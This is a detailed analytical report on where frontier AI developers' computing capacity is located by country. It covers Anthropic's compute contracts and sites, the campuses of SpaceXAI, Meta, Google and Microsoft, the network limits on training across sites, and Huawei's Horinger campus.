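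Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to the November 10 amendment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030.

The table shows the main contracts with a known supplier. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX amount is from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

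| Supplier | Amount | Main exit or condition | Known location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall | Not public |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Amazon's uncorrected material breach | New Carlisle, Indiana, and unknown sites |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach or late delivery | Not public |
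| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, after an initial period | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion over six years | Nscale must try to obtain financing | West Virginia |
| Lambda | About $35 billion | Nearly all of it ends if Lambda cannot secure its building lease | Texas |
| Volta | $10 billion over six years | Not public | Tydal, Norway |

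Published accounts of the filing break down the commitments by supplier, not by host country. The minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total at the start of November, and the location of most of the capacity they cover is not public. The Norwegian contract is worth about 1% of the total.

Anthropic may never receive some of the capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments are subject to conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or to termination rights. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027, so most of it is presumably for data centers that do not exist yet.

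### Anthropic Direct

Through its Anthropic Direct program, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers that partners run for it. It leases the buildings first and commits to most of the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Anthropic probably has more influence over the location than under an ordinary cloud contract, where the supplier may decide which data centers to use.

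Anthropic owns little under the Direct program. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest. The first Direct data center started operating in 2026. The S-1 lists Fluidstack as a provider of development and operating services.

The best-documented part of this buildout is five American sites for TPUs, the chips Google designs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists the sites' planned IT power and the debt developers have raised to build them.

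| Site | Developer | IT power (MW) | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | $5.7 billion |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | $3.2 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | $3.3 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | $1.3 billion |
| **Total** | | **1,428** | **$15.2 billion** |

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's project companies own the buildings, Fluidstack rents them for an initial ten years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and operating services. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrowed $34.5 billion from investors to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and Broadcom has made a similar promise for most of the chip debt.

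This division of roles makes it hard to count capacity by chip owner. Epoch AI's site data list Fluidstack as the owner at Lake Mariner, but Epoch's description of the financing suggests that AI XPV Platform owns the chips. Counting by host country is much easier because all five buildings are in the United States.

Additional Direct sites will probably also be in the United States. In August 2026 Anthropic, the Australian asset manager Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC set up Theseus Infrastructure to build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie (2026) describes an "initial focus on the United States", so Theseus could build in other countries later.

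### New Carlisle

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the second-largest known site that Anthropic uses, after Colossus 2 in Memphis, where Anthropic rents an unknown share of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of power and the computing equivalent of 818,000 H100 GPUs. If Anthropic uses 5 to 6 GW in total, New Carlisle provides 17 to 21% of it.

The site was even more important a year earlier. At the end of 2025, it had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Those chips would need about 630 MW at the campus's current ratio of power to computing capacity, or 45% of the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo.

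In April 2026, Anthropic and Amazon agreed on an expansion that aimed to bring 1 GW of Trainium capacity online that year. New Carlisle grew by only about 400 MW in 2026. If the target meant new capacity and Amazon met it, about 600 MW more is running at sites that nobody has publicly matched to Anthropic. Those sites may well be in the United States, where Amazon has many standard buildings that Epoch AI's method cannot measure.

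### The Colossus rental

In May 2026, Anthropic began renting computing capacity in Memphis from SpaceX, which owned the Colossus data centers after merging with xAI. The first agreement covers all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the deal at more than 220,000 chips and more than 300 MW.

Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under this agreement, which runs to May 2029. A later agreement raises the total to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

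The amount of Colossus 2 capacity that Anthropic rents is not public. At a uniform price per megawatt, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 740 MW in total. That estimate is probably too high, because SpaceX may charge more per megawatt for the newer chips in Colossus 2.

SpaceX had not delivered all the capacity by the third quarter. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in $5.0 billion in revenue that quarter, or about $1.7 billion a month. Anthropic reported buying the same dollar amount of computing under short-term commitments, and said it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under longer contracts.

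The known prices fit that description. The first Colossus agreement costs about $50 million a year per megawatt, while Anthropic's contract with Nscale costs about $16 million. This gap is partly misleading because the Colossus price also covers capacity in Colossus 2 that the 300 MW figure may exclude. The rest is presumably a premium for chips that are already running and that Anthropic can give up quickly.

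### West Virginia and other contracted American sites

Anthropic has contracted with Nscale for about 460 MW over six years at the Monarch campus in West Virginia (Kobie, 2026, in *Reports*). Nscale plans to install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there and start operating by the end of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *冲刺IPO之际 Anthropic据悉豪掷450亿美元锁定AI算力* (2026). At the computing capacity per megawatt that Epoch AI expects for Shackelford, 460 MW would provide about 1.2 million H100e, roughly equal to Anthropic's total supply at the end of 2025.

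Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* describes a three-building, 1.35 GW campus that would cost $71 billion, so Anthropic's share is about the size of one building. A count by chip owner would credit Anthropic's West Virginia capacity to Britain, Nscale's home country. That capacity is nearly four times what Anthropic has contracted at Tydal.

Hut 8 is developing the Texas data center, Nvidia holds the lease, and Lambda will rent about 350 MW of capacity to Anthropic, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*. Anthropic also appears to be the customer for about 401 MW at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists among Anthropic's commitments. TeraWulf plans to deliver that capacity in 2027 and 2028 under a twenty-year lease.

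### Tydal and other possible sites abroad

In August 2026 Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a newly launched cloud company, according to *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026). London-based Volta will use Nvidia chips at a hydro-powered data center in Tydal, in central Norway. The bitcoin mining company Bitdeer is leasing the site to Volta for 16 years for $4.7 billion, according to *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单* (钟, 2026). *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal* (Fossen, 2026) reports that the site is meant to supply AI services to Europe.

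Reports give the site's power as either 121 or 133 MW, most likely because 121 MW is IT power and 133 MW is facility power. That would be an overhead of 10%, which is below the usual 20 to 50% but plausible in a cold place with efficient cooling.

If Tydal used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Abilene does, its 121 MW would provide about 150,000 H100e. Tydal would then have 12% as much power as the New Carlisle site in Indiana but 18% as much computing capacity, because New Carlisle's Trainium chips do less computing per watt.

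None of Volta's chips are known to be running at Tydal yet. In late August JPMorgan was still approaching lenders about a $5 billion loan package for Volta, according to *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026). Building and equipping 121 MW would cost about $4.6 billion at Abilene's prices, and Volta had raised only $300 million from investors, so it probably needs most of the loan to fulfill the contract.

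Anthropic may also use a site in Canada. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) lists Norway and Canada as the only countries where Anthropic has disclosed commitments to renewable power. For Canada, it cites a $10 billion plan by the energy company EverWind to build a data center campus at Point Tupper, Nova Scotia, and develop renewable energy across the province. Anthropic is presumably the intended tenant, but it is unclear how much capacity it would get.

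No other foreign site with a known size appears to be public. The unnamed AI laboratory that signed for the planned 200 MW data center in Jämsä, Finland, could equally be Anthropic or a competitor. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports negotiations that could add about another 460 MW at the first contract's price per megawatt. If Nscale supplied that capacity from one of its European sites, it would add far more to Anthropic's foreign share than Tydal does.

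### Anthropic's capacity by country

The table adds up the named sites. For Memphis, it counts only Colossus 1, at the minimum of 300 MW, because the rented part of Colossus 2 is unknown.

| Site | Supplier | Power (MW) | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | Running |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceX | 300 | Running |
| Five sites for Google chips | Fluidstack | 1,428 | At least one probably running in part |
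| Monarch, West Virginia | Nscale | 460 | Due by the end of 2027 |
| Kentucky campus | TeraWulf | 401 | Due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Texas site | Lambda | 350 | In development |
| **United States** | | **3,976** | |
| Tydal, Norway | Volta | 121 | Not known to be running |

New Carlisle and Colossus 1 together have 1,337 MW running, and Anthropic has no known capacity in operation outside the United States. But the two sites account for only about a quarter of Anthropic's forecast total. The next table assumes, as in the estimate for OpenAI, that 80% of the capacity with no known location is in the United States.

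| | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's total (MW) | 1,400 | 5,000–6,000 (forecast) |
| Known American sites | 45% | 22–27% |
| Known foreign sites | 0% | 0% |
| Location unknown | 55% | 73–78% |
| United States, with 80% of the unknown part | 89% | 84–85% |

The share drops from 89% to about 85% because analysts have located a smaller part of a much larger total. The drop is not evidence that Anthropic moved work abroad. No site is known for the end of 2024, so the same method would return the assumed 80% for that date.

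Once suppliers deliver all the capacity at the listed sites, Norway will have 121 of 4,097 MW, or 3.0% (3.2% if Anthropic has given up Colossus 1 by then). Better Data Center Project has matched more of the contracts to sites, about 5.9 to 9.6 GW of the 15 GW Anthropic had contracted by October 2026. Tydal, the Norwegian site, would be 1 to 2% of that matched capacity and 0.8% of the full 15 GW.

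The possible sites in Finland and Canada could raise the foreign share considerably. Adding all 200 MW at Jämsä to the named sites would bring it to 7%. A rough ceiling for Point Tupper's capacity can be estimated from the five Fluidstack projects, whose developers borrowed $10.6 million per megawatt for the buildings. At that rate, EverWind's $10 billion would pay for about 940 MW if none of it went to wind farms or other power supply. Together with Tydal, that would put 21% of Anthropic's identified capacity abroad. The real figure should be well below this, since the plan includes renewable energy and buildings usually cost more than developers borrow for them.

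That still leaves 5.4 to 9.1 GW of contracted capacity with no publicly known site. This capacity probably includes much of what Google, Amazon and Microsoft have promised, and perhaps what is covered by a reported $6.8 billion contract with CoreWeave, which has data centers in the United States and Europe. The foreign share of this capacity could be much higher than 3%.

### What renting means for location

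A tenant can move work to another country without building anything, as long as suitable capacity is available there. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. It has spent years developing software that assigns work to different chips and cloud companies. That lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

The type of chip still limits where work can go. Software written for Trainium in Indiana must be adapted for Nvidia chips before it can run at Tydal. Work already on Nvidia chips in Memphis would be easier to move, and more suppliers in more countries offer Nvidia chips than Trainium. Inference is also easier to move than training.

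Contracts are a tighter limit. If Anthropic stopped using Amazon's data centers, it would still owe the minimum payments until 2036, unless Amazon broke the contract. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers are much freer to leave. If demand fell, Anthropic would have a strong reason to fill the capacity it must pay for anyway before renting more. Nearly all of the identified part of that capacity is in the United States.

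Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20 years, compared with five years for its chip leases from Broadcom. Several planned sites will also have their own gas plants, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel. Better Data Center Project estimates the plants' total capacity at 2.5 GW. Anthropic can replace the chips at these sites every few years, but it cannot move the power plants to another country.

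Anthropic has said that demand for its products consistently exceeds its computing capacity, so it probably could not move the work from New Carlisle elsewhere without cutting back on something else. It usually arranges new capacity 12 to 18 months before using it.

The Memphis rental is the easiest to end, for SpaceX as well as for Anthropic. SpaceX competes with Anthropic and may want the chips for its own models. If SpaceX gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic could lose Colossus 1 in April, at least half a year before Nscale expects to open its West Virginia site. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and the S-1 warns that they could put their own computing needs first.

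Volta's lease on the Tydal building lasts ten years longer than its contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic does not renew, the data center could serve another company from about 2032. The capacity would stay in Norway, but Anthropic would again have no known capacity there.

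## Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI: companies that own their campuses

Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI own most of the AI chips they use, and nearly all the sites that analysts have matched to them are in the United States. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has almost all its capacity in and around Memphis, Tennessee, while Google's chips are spread over at least 15 American sites. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the only operating foreign site linked to any of the four is in Sines, Portugal, where Microsoft rents chips. But analysts have located only a small part of the AI capacity that Google and Meta own, so each company could have a good deal of it abroad.

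### Owned capacity and capacity for frontier models

Google and Meta use large parts of their AI capacity for purposes other than frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each frontier developer used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The table compares these estimates with the capacity their parent companies owned.

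| Company | Owned, end of 2025 (H100e) | Used for its own frontier models (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 1,583,000 | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 996,000 | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | At least 550,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.7 million |

Probably only about 4 million H100e of Google's total was running, because new chips take time to install. OpenAI, with an estimated 1.74 million, may have had more capacity for frontier models than Google, although it owned almost none of the chips it used. The intervals for the two companies overlap so much that it is uncertain which had more.

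Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 35% of world capacity, or 7 million H100e, at the end of 2025, which sets a rough ceiling for Microsoft. This estimate starts from the 71% of world capacity owned by the five hyperscalers and subtracts Google's share, about a quarter of world capacity, and Meta's, about a tenth.

### SpaceXAI in Memphis

In the summer of 2024, xAI took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis and installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips there in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Epoch AI estimates that the site, Colossus 1, had a quarter of those chips running by August 11 and all of them by early September. By June 2026, it had 340 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to about 276,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*.

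Colossus 2, also in Memphis, now has more than five times as much computing capacity. The table combines the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* with the organization's estimate from late November 2026.

| Date | IT power (MW) | H100e | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 | 278,000 | First 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips |
| April 2026 | 490 | 556,000 | Another 110,000 chips, of the newer GB300 type |
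| June 2026 | 946 | 1,112,000 | At least 220,000 more GB300s |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | Not explained |
| February 2027 | 1,531 | 1,824,000 | Projected completion of a third building |

The chip counts come from SpaceX's prospectus, so the figures up to June are better supported than most of Epoch AI's estimates. The November figure is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. The extra 300 MW is about half the growth that Epoch AI had projected for February, so SpaceXAI may have opened part of the third building early. Epoch AI may also have been late to record growth from the summer or fall.

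SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, says the first cluster at Colossus 2 came online in 91 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100 MW data center. The comparison favors the company, which reused an existing building. Satellite images also show land clearing next to that building in February 2025, almost eight months before Epoch AI's analysts judged the first cluster to be running, so the 91 days presumably start at a later stage, such as the installation of equipment. Eight months is still very fast.

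Part of the speed came from generating electricity on site or nearby. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get permission to run them sooner. Measured AI describes the whole Colossus cluster as three buildings straddling the state line, so some of the computing may also be in Mississippi.

SpaceX had 1.4 GW of computing capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE. Epoch AI's June estimates for the two Colossus sites total 1,286 MW, or 92% of that. The difference could come from smaller sites or from different ways of measuring power. The only small site with a published estimate is in the Atlanta area, which Globaia puts at 17 MW and about 11,500 H100e. xAI reportedly also owns or uses a data center in Portland.

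With the November figure for Colossus 2, the Memphis sites have about 1,586 MW and 1.75 million H100e, or 99% of SpaceXAI's known capacity. No other frontier developer appears to depend so heavily on one place. A regional power failure or a court order against the turbines could affect nearly everything the company runs.

SpaceXAI rents out part of this capacity. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for capacity from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bavto (2026). At the price per megawatt of Anthropic's first agreement, Google's payments would cover about 220 MW and Anthropic's full payments roughly 740 MW. The two companies would then have very roughly 60% of the Memphis capacity.

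The rentals have quickly changed SpaceX's finances. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports $7.6 billion of AI revenue for the third quarter, partly from computing leases. SpaceXAI still trains its own models in Memphis. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), places Grok 5's training at Colossus 2 in May.

SpaceX aims for up to 20 GW of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027, though S&P Global (2026) gives 15 GW as the more realistic outcome. Even 15 GW would be almost as much as the 15.7 GW of IT power at all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026, and ten times what Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2. Most of that capacity would need sites that nobody has publicly identified. The company's only large announced site abroad, 500 MW in Saudi Arabia, would be a small part of the 15 GW.

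### Meta in Ohio and Louisiana

Meta uses AI chips to rank content and ads in its apps. When someone opens Instagram, a recommender system orders posts, videos and ads by predicting which ones they will respond to. Many of these systems are now large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and Meta runs them for a very large number of users. According to Epoch AI, Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos.

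By outside estimates, Meta split its computing capacity about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025. It gave frontier models much higher priority later that year, so their share has probably grown. Meta also started renting capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a count of its own chips leaves out part of what it uses. The Google contract alone is worth $10 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025).

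**Prometheus**, in New Albany, Ohio, is Meta's largest operating AI site. It consists of conventional data centers, space in other companies' buildings and rows of weatherproof tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the site had 471 MW and 536,000 H100e at the end of August 2026.

That estimate rests on unusually direct evidence. Infrared drone video showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents (67%). At the gas plant next door, turbines with 69% of the plant's capacity were running. Epoch AI's earlier estimates were much higher. In June it put Prometheus at about 680,000 H100e for mid-May, but it later cut that figure to 419,000. By the revised estimates, New Carlisle was larger than Prometheus throughout the spring, and Prometheus was never the largest site.

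Epoch AI projects that Meta's Prometheus campus will have a capacity of 676 MW and 770,000 H100e from November 30, 2026. This depends on Meta finishing two gas plants, one of which had all its turbines in place but none running in September. The observed figure is 471 MW. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,022 MW in 2028.

**Hyperion**, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has no chips running yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the first phase will open in early 2028 with 1,632 MW and 4.1 million H100e, almost twice the total computing capacity Meta owned at the end of 2025. By April 2026, two buildings had finished roofs.

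Meta has said Hyperion will eventually have 5 GW of capacity. Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence for that much at this location alone, since the grid connection it knows of is for 1.8 GW. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the projected cost at more than $200 billion and describes ten gas-fired plants totalling over 7 GW. That cost is consistent with the 5 GW plan, because Epoch AI's estimate of $61.8 billion for the first phase is nearly the same per gigawatt.

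Hyperion will also be less clearly Meta's property than Prometheus. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors will own part of the data center but still assigns the chips to Meta.

Four more Meta sites appear in Epoch AI's June data: Temple in Texas, Jeffersonville in Indiana, Rosemount in Minnesota and Kuna in Idaho. Each was due to have between 170,000 and 210,000 H100e by the end of September 2026.

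Meta's AI capacity outside the United States is almost undocumented. *Full list of known and upcoming Facebook datacenters as of May 2026* (Saltman, 2026) lists 32 Meta data centers running or under construction worldwide in April 2026. Those abroad include long-established sites in Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Singapore. They may well hold AI chips for ranking content, but Meta does not publish how many. All the large sites that analysts have linked to its frontier models are in the United States.

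### Google's many sites

Google owns more AI computing capacity than any other company, but its largest known site has less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. About half of Google's capacity went to its cloud business in 2025, and the company planned to give that business slightly more than half in 2026. The cloud business serves outside customers, including Anthropic and businesses that use Google's Gemini models. Google divides the rest between its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and internal uses such as search and advertising.

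The next table groups the 15 Google sites in Epoch AI's data that were running or due to be running by November 2026. Most of the figures are estimates and projections from June, but the one for Pryor is from September.

| Area | Sites | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Pryor | 640,000 |
| Central Ohio | New Albany, Columbus, Lancaster | 520,000 |
| Eastern Nebraska and western Iowa | Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln, Council Bluffs | 510,000 |
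| Texas | Goodnight, Midlothian, Red Oak | 380,000 |
| Arizona, Nevada and Oregon | Mesa, Storey County, The Dalles | 350,000 |
| Missouri | Kansas City | 100,000 |
| **Total** | | **2,500,000** |

Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* estimates 368 MW of IT power at the site, nearly all of it in a converted warehouse. Drone video from September 8, 2026 showed fans running on the warehouse's cooling towers. The profile names only two older types of Google chip, but its estimate for the warehouse is about 1,900 H100e per megawatt, four times the figure for the older building beside it, so the warehouse presumably holds a newer generation. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the site as speculative.

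The Ohio and Nebraska clusters each consist of several campuses close enough together to share work. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* counts four Google campuses in three Ohio counties, including one across the road from Meta's campus in New Albany. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's sites around Columbus have more than 1 GW of capacity, about 500 MW of it for AI, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders often cannot tell which part of such a campus is used for AI, so the campus total can easily overstate its AI capacity.

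Google's next sites are much larger. In June, Epoch AI projected that Goodnight, in the Texas Panhandle, would have 2 million H100e by October 2027 and that Fort Wayne, Indiana, would have 1.4 million by the spring of 2028.

Google's biggest announced AI project abroad is in Visakhapatnam, in Andhra Pradesh, India. In October 2025 the company promised to invest about $15 billion there over five years, including in a gigawatt-scale data center campus with the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, $15 billion would pay for about 400 MW of capacity, including chips, so reaching a gigawatt would take more money from Google or its partners. No AI chips are known to be running at the campus. A full gigawatt would be less than Colossus 2's current power but nearly three times that of Google's site in Pryor.

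The company also has data centers in Europe, Asia and South America, and in some of them it rents its own AI chips to cloud customers. The AI capacity of these data centers is not public.

Google probably trains its largest models in the United States. Every site that Epoch AI links to Google DeepMind is there, and there is no public evidence that Google trains these models elsewhere. But Epoch AI's links are partly guesses, and its search methods work best in the United States. Google has said that it trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, in several data centers, but it did not name them.

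### Microsoft and the Fairwater campuses

Fairwater is Microsoft's network of data centers designed mainly for training. Two are running, one in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, and one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.

| | Fairwater Atlanta | Fairwater Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| First running | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| IT power, late 2026 | 636 MW | 369 MW |
| H100e, late 2026 | 769,000 | 446,000 |
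| Projected IT power, 2028 | 636 MW | 2,263 MW |
| Projected H100e, 2028 | 769,000 | 4,528,000 |

The Wisconsin campus would have the most power of any site whose final size Epoch AI has estimated. But Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* attributes most of the increase to nine buildings where workers were still preparing the ground in May 2026. The 2028 date assumes that all nine will take the average two years to build from that point, and is not based on a schedule. The second building, due in February 2027, is much further along.

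Microsoft rents out much of this capacity. OpenAI is among the largest customers near Atlanta, and Herrera (2025) also lists Mistral, xAI and Microsoft's own model developers as users. Four competing developers from two countries could be training models in the same Georgia buildings. A count by tenant would assign Mistral's share to France, but any French legal order would still have to go through an American company and site.

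Microsoft's other known American sites are in Arizona, Iowa and Texas. They include a Texas campus called Helios, where Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave. Together with Fairwater, these sites have about 1.85 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Sines had about 32,000, or 1.7% of Microsoft's known total. If Sines is as large as its part of the Nscale contract suggests, the foreign share is still under 3%.

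This share should grow, because Epoch AI projects 470,000 H100e at Sines by September 2027, and the first 52,000 chips planned for Narvik in Norway would add about 130,000 H100e. But Microsoft is expanding more in the United States, where Epoch AI projects 1.5 million H100e at its new buildings in Abilene by the end of 2027. If all these plans and Fairwater Wisconsin go ahead, about 7% of Microsoft's known capacity would be abroad in mid-2028. Its withdrawal from Loughton in Britain does not change this figure much, because the site would have had only about 58,000 H100e.

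All these figures exclude AI chips in Microsoft's ordinary cloud data centers, many of which are outside the United States. Those data centers matter more for running finished models than for training new ones.

### Known capacity by country

This table adds up the computing capacity of the sites described above, in millions of H100e. It includes chips Microsoft rents as well as those it owns.

| Company | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | November 2026 | Share abroad, November 2026 |
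|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0% |
| Meta | 0 | 0.26 | 1.32 | 0% |
| Google | 0.26 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.88 | 1.7% |

The table is incomplete. It shows zero for Meta in 2024 because the company's AI chips, already very large in number, were in older buildings that Epoch AI does not track. Microsoft's figure for 2024 is a rough estimate for a single site in Iowa. Part of the growth in the table after 2024 comes from analysts finding the new sites, which are larger and easier to identify than the old ones.

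The table covers about 24% of the capacity Google was running at the end of 2025 and 11% of what Meta owned. If 80% of the rest was in the United States, as assumed earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic, the American share was about 85% for Google and 82% for Meta. These results mostly reflect the assumption. SpaceXAI is the only one of the four whose American share can be established from known sites, which covered about 92% of the capacity it used.

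### Why training runs need chips close together

A large training run is one calculation divided among many thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The two main ways to divide it place very different demands on the network.

In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of a single layer of the model. They must combine their results before any of them can start on the next layer. For a model with 100 layers, this can mean about 400 exchanges for each batch of data, counting the passes forward and back through the layers. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 meters of optical fiber, so distance adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to 400 exchanges inside a building. Over 1,100 km, each exchange would take at least 5.6 milliseconds, and the chips would spend more than two seconds per batch waiting for signals. Builders therefore put these chips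 in the same rack or hall.

Data parallelism is easier to spread over long distances. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. At the end of each step, the groups average the changes they have calculated for the model, and all continue from the same point. They need only one large exchange per step, so a delay of several milliseconds hardly matters.

The amount of data is the harder problem. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending it would take 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second and 0.16 seconds at 100 terabits per second. If a training step takes ten seconds, the slower connection would leave the chips idle most of the time, unless they could do other work during the transfer. The faster connection costs much more across several states than between neighboring buildings.

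These constraints favor a single large campus, which needs a very large supply of electricity in one place. They help explain why companies build gigawatt sites in Texas, Ohio and Louisiana instead of placing a few megawatts in each of many countries.

### Training across several campuses

Microsoft connects its Fairwater sites with a dedicated optical network. The Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, and the company spread the network over several regions to avoid exhausting the power available in any one region, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes separate network layers for traffic within a rack, within a site and between sites. Microsoft can keep the constant exchanges of tensor parallelism within a rack and send only less frequent exchanges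 between sites.

Together, the two campuses have about 1,005 MW and 1.2 million H100e, somewhat less than Colossus 2 has at a single site. Joint training became possible only when the Wisconsin site opened in April 2026. The 1,100 km connection between the campuses works, but it is not a confirmed distance record for training, because Microsoft does not appear to have named a model that it or OpenAI trained across both.

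Google's experience with training across multiple data centers goes back further, to Gemini Ultra in 2023. The distances between the sites are not public, but Google's clusters in Ohio and Nebraska suggest that many could be tens of kilometers.

Smaller projects have trained models across much greater distances by exchanging results less often. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents. Each group of chips worked alone for about a hundred steps before the groups averaged their results. The model was far smaller than those of frontier developers, and it is uncertain how well this method works for the largest models, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

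Companies need these methods less if single sites keep up with the largest training runs. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100e in late 2027 if the trend continued. No site has that much today, but Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin are both due to pass it in 2028. Joining campuses therefore lets most companies start a very large run about a year earlier, or use power that is available only in smaller amounts.

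A developer could in principle spread such a run across several European countries, since Atlanta and Mount Pleasant are about as far apart as Paris and Copenhagen. It would need very fast connections between the sites, and any host government could interrupt the run. No frontier developer has announced training a model across a national border, and the companies that have built such connections have so far used them to reach more electricity in the United States.

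## Chinese developers: sites in China and rented capacity in Southeast Asia

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best-documented AI site in China, with an estimated 81,000 H100e. One campus in Malaysia had more than three times as much by January 2026. Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere because export controls keep them from buying enough for use at home. None appears to have published how much of its capacity is abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 could cut off their access to much of that foreign capacity.

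### Horinger

Huawei began clearing land in three zones at Horinger in October 2023. Only two have enough cooling for AI chips. Epoch AI uses mainly satellite images to estimate when each building started running.

| Estimated date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 | Moving fans on a finished building |
| May 12, 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 | Moving fans and parked cars |
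| August 18, 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 | Moving fans |
| December 22, 2026 | 4 | 216 | 104,000 | Local government notice, plus three months to install servers |
| February 17, 2028 | 5 | 351 | 141,000 | Pace of earlier construction |

The analysts did not count the second building as running until May 2026. In March, it had its cooling towers, but no water vapor was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof.

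The installed chips probably need less than the full 170 MW. If Huawei's racks are as full as the area's reported average of 76%, the chips need about 129 MW.

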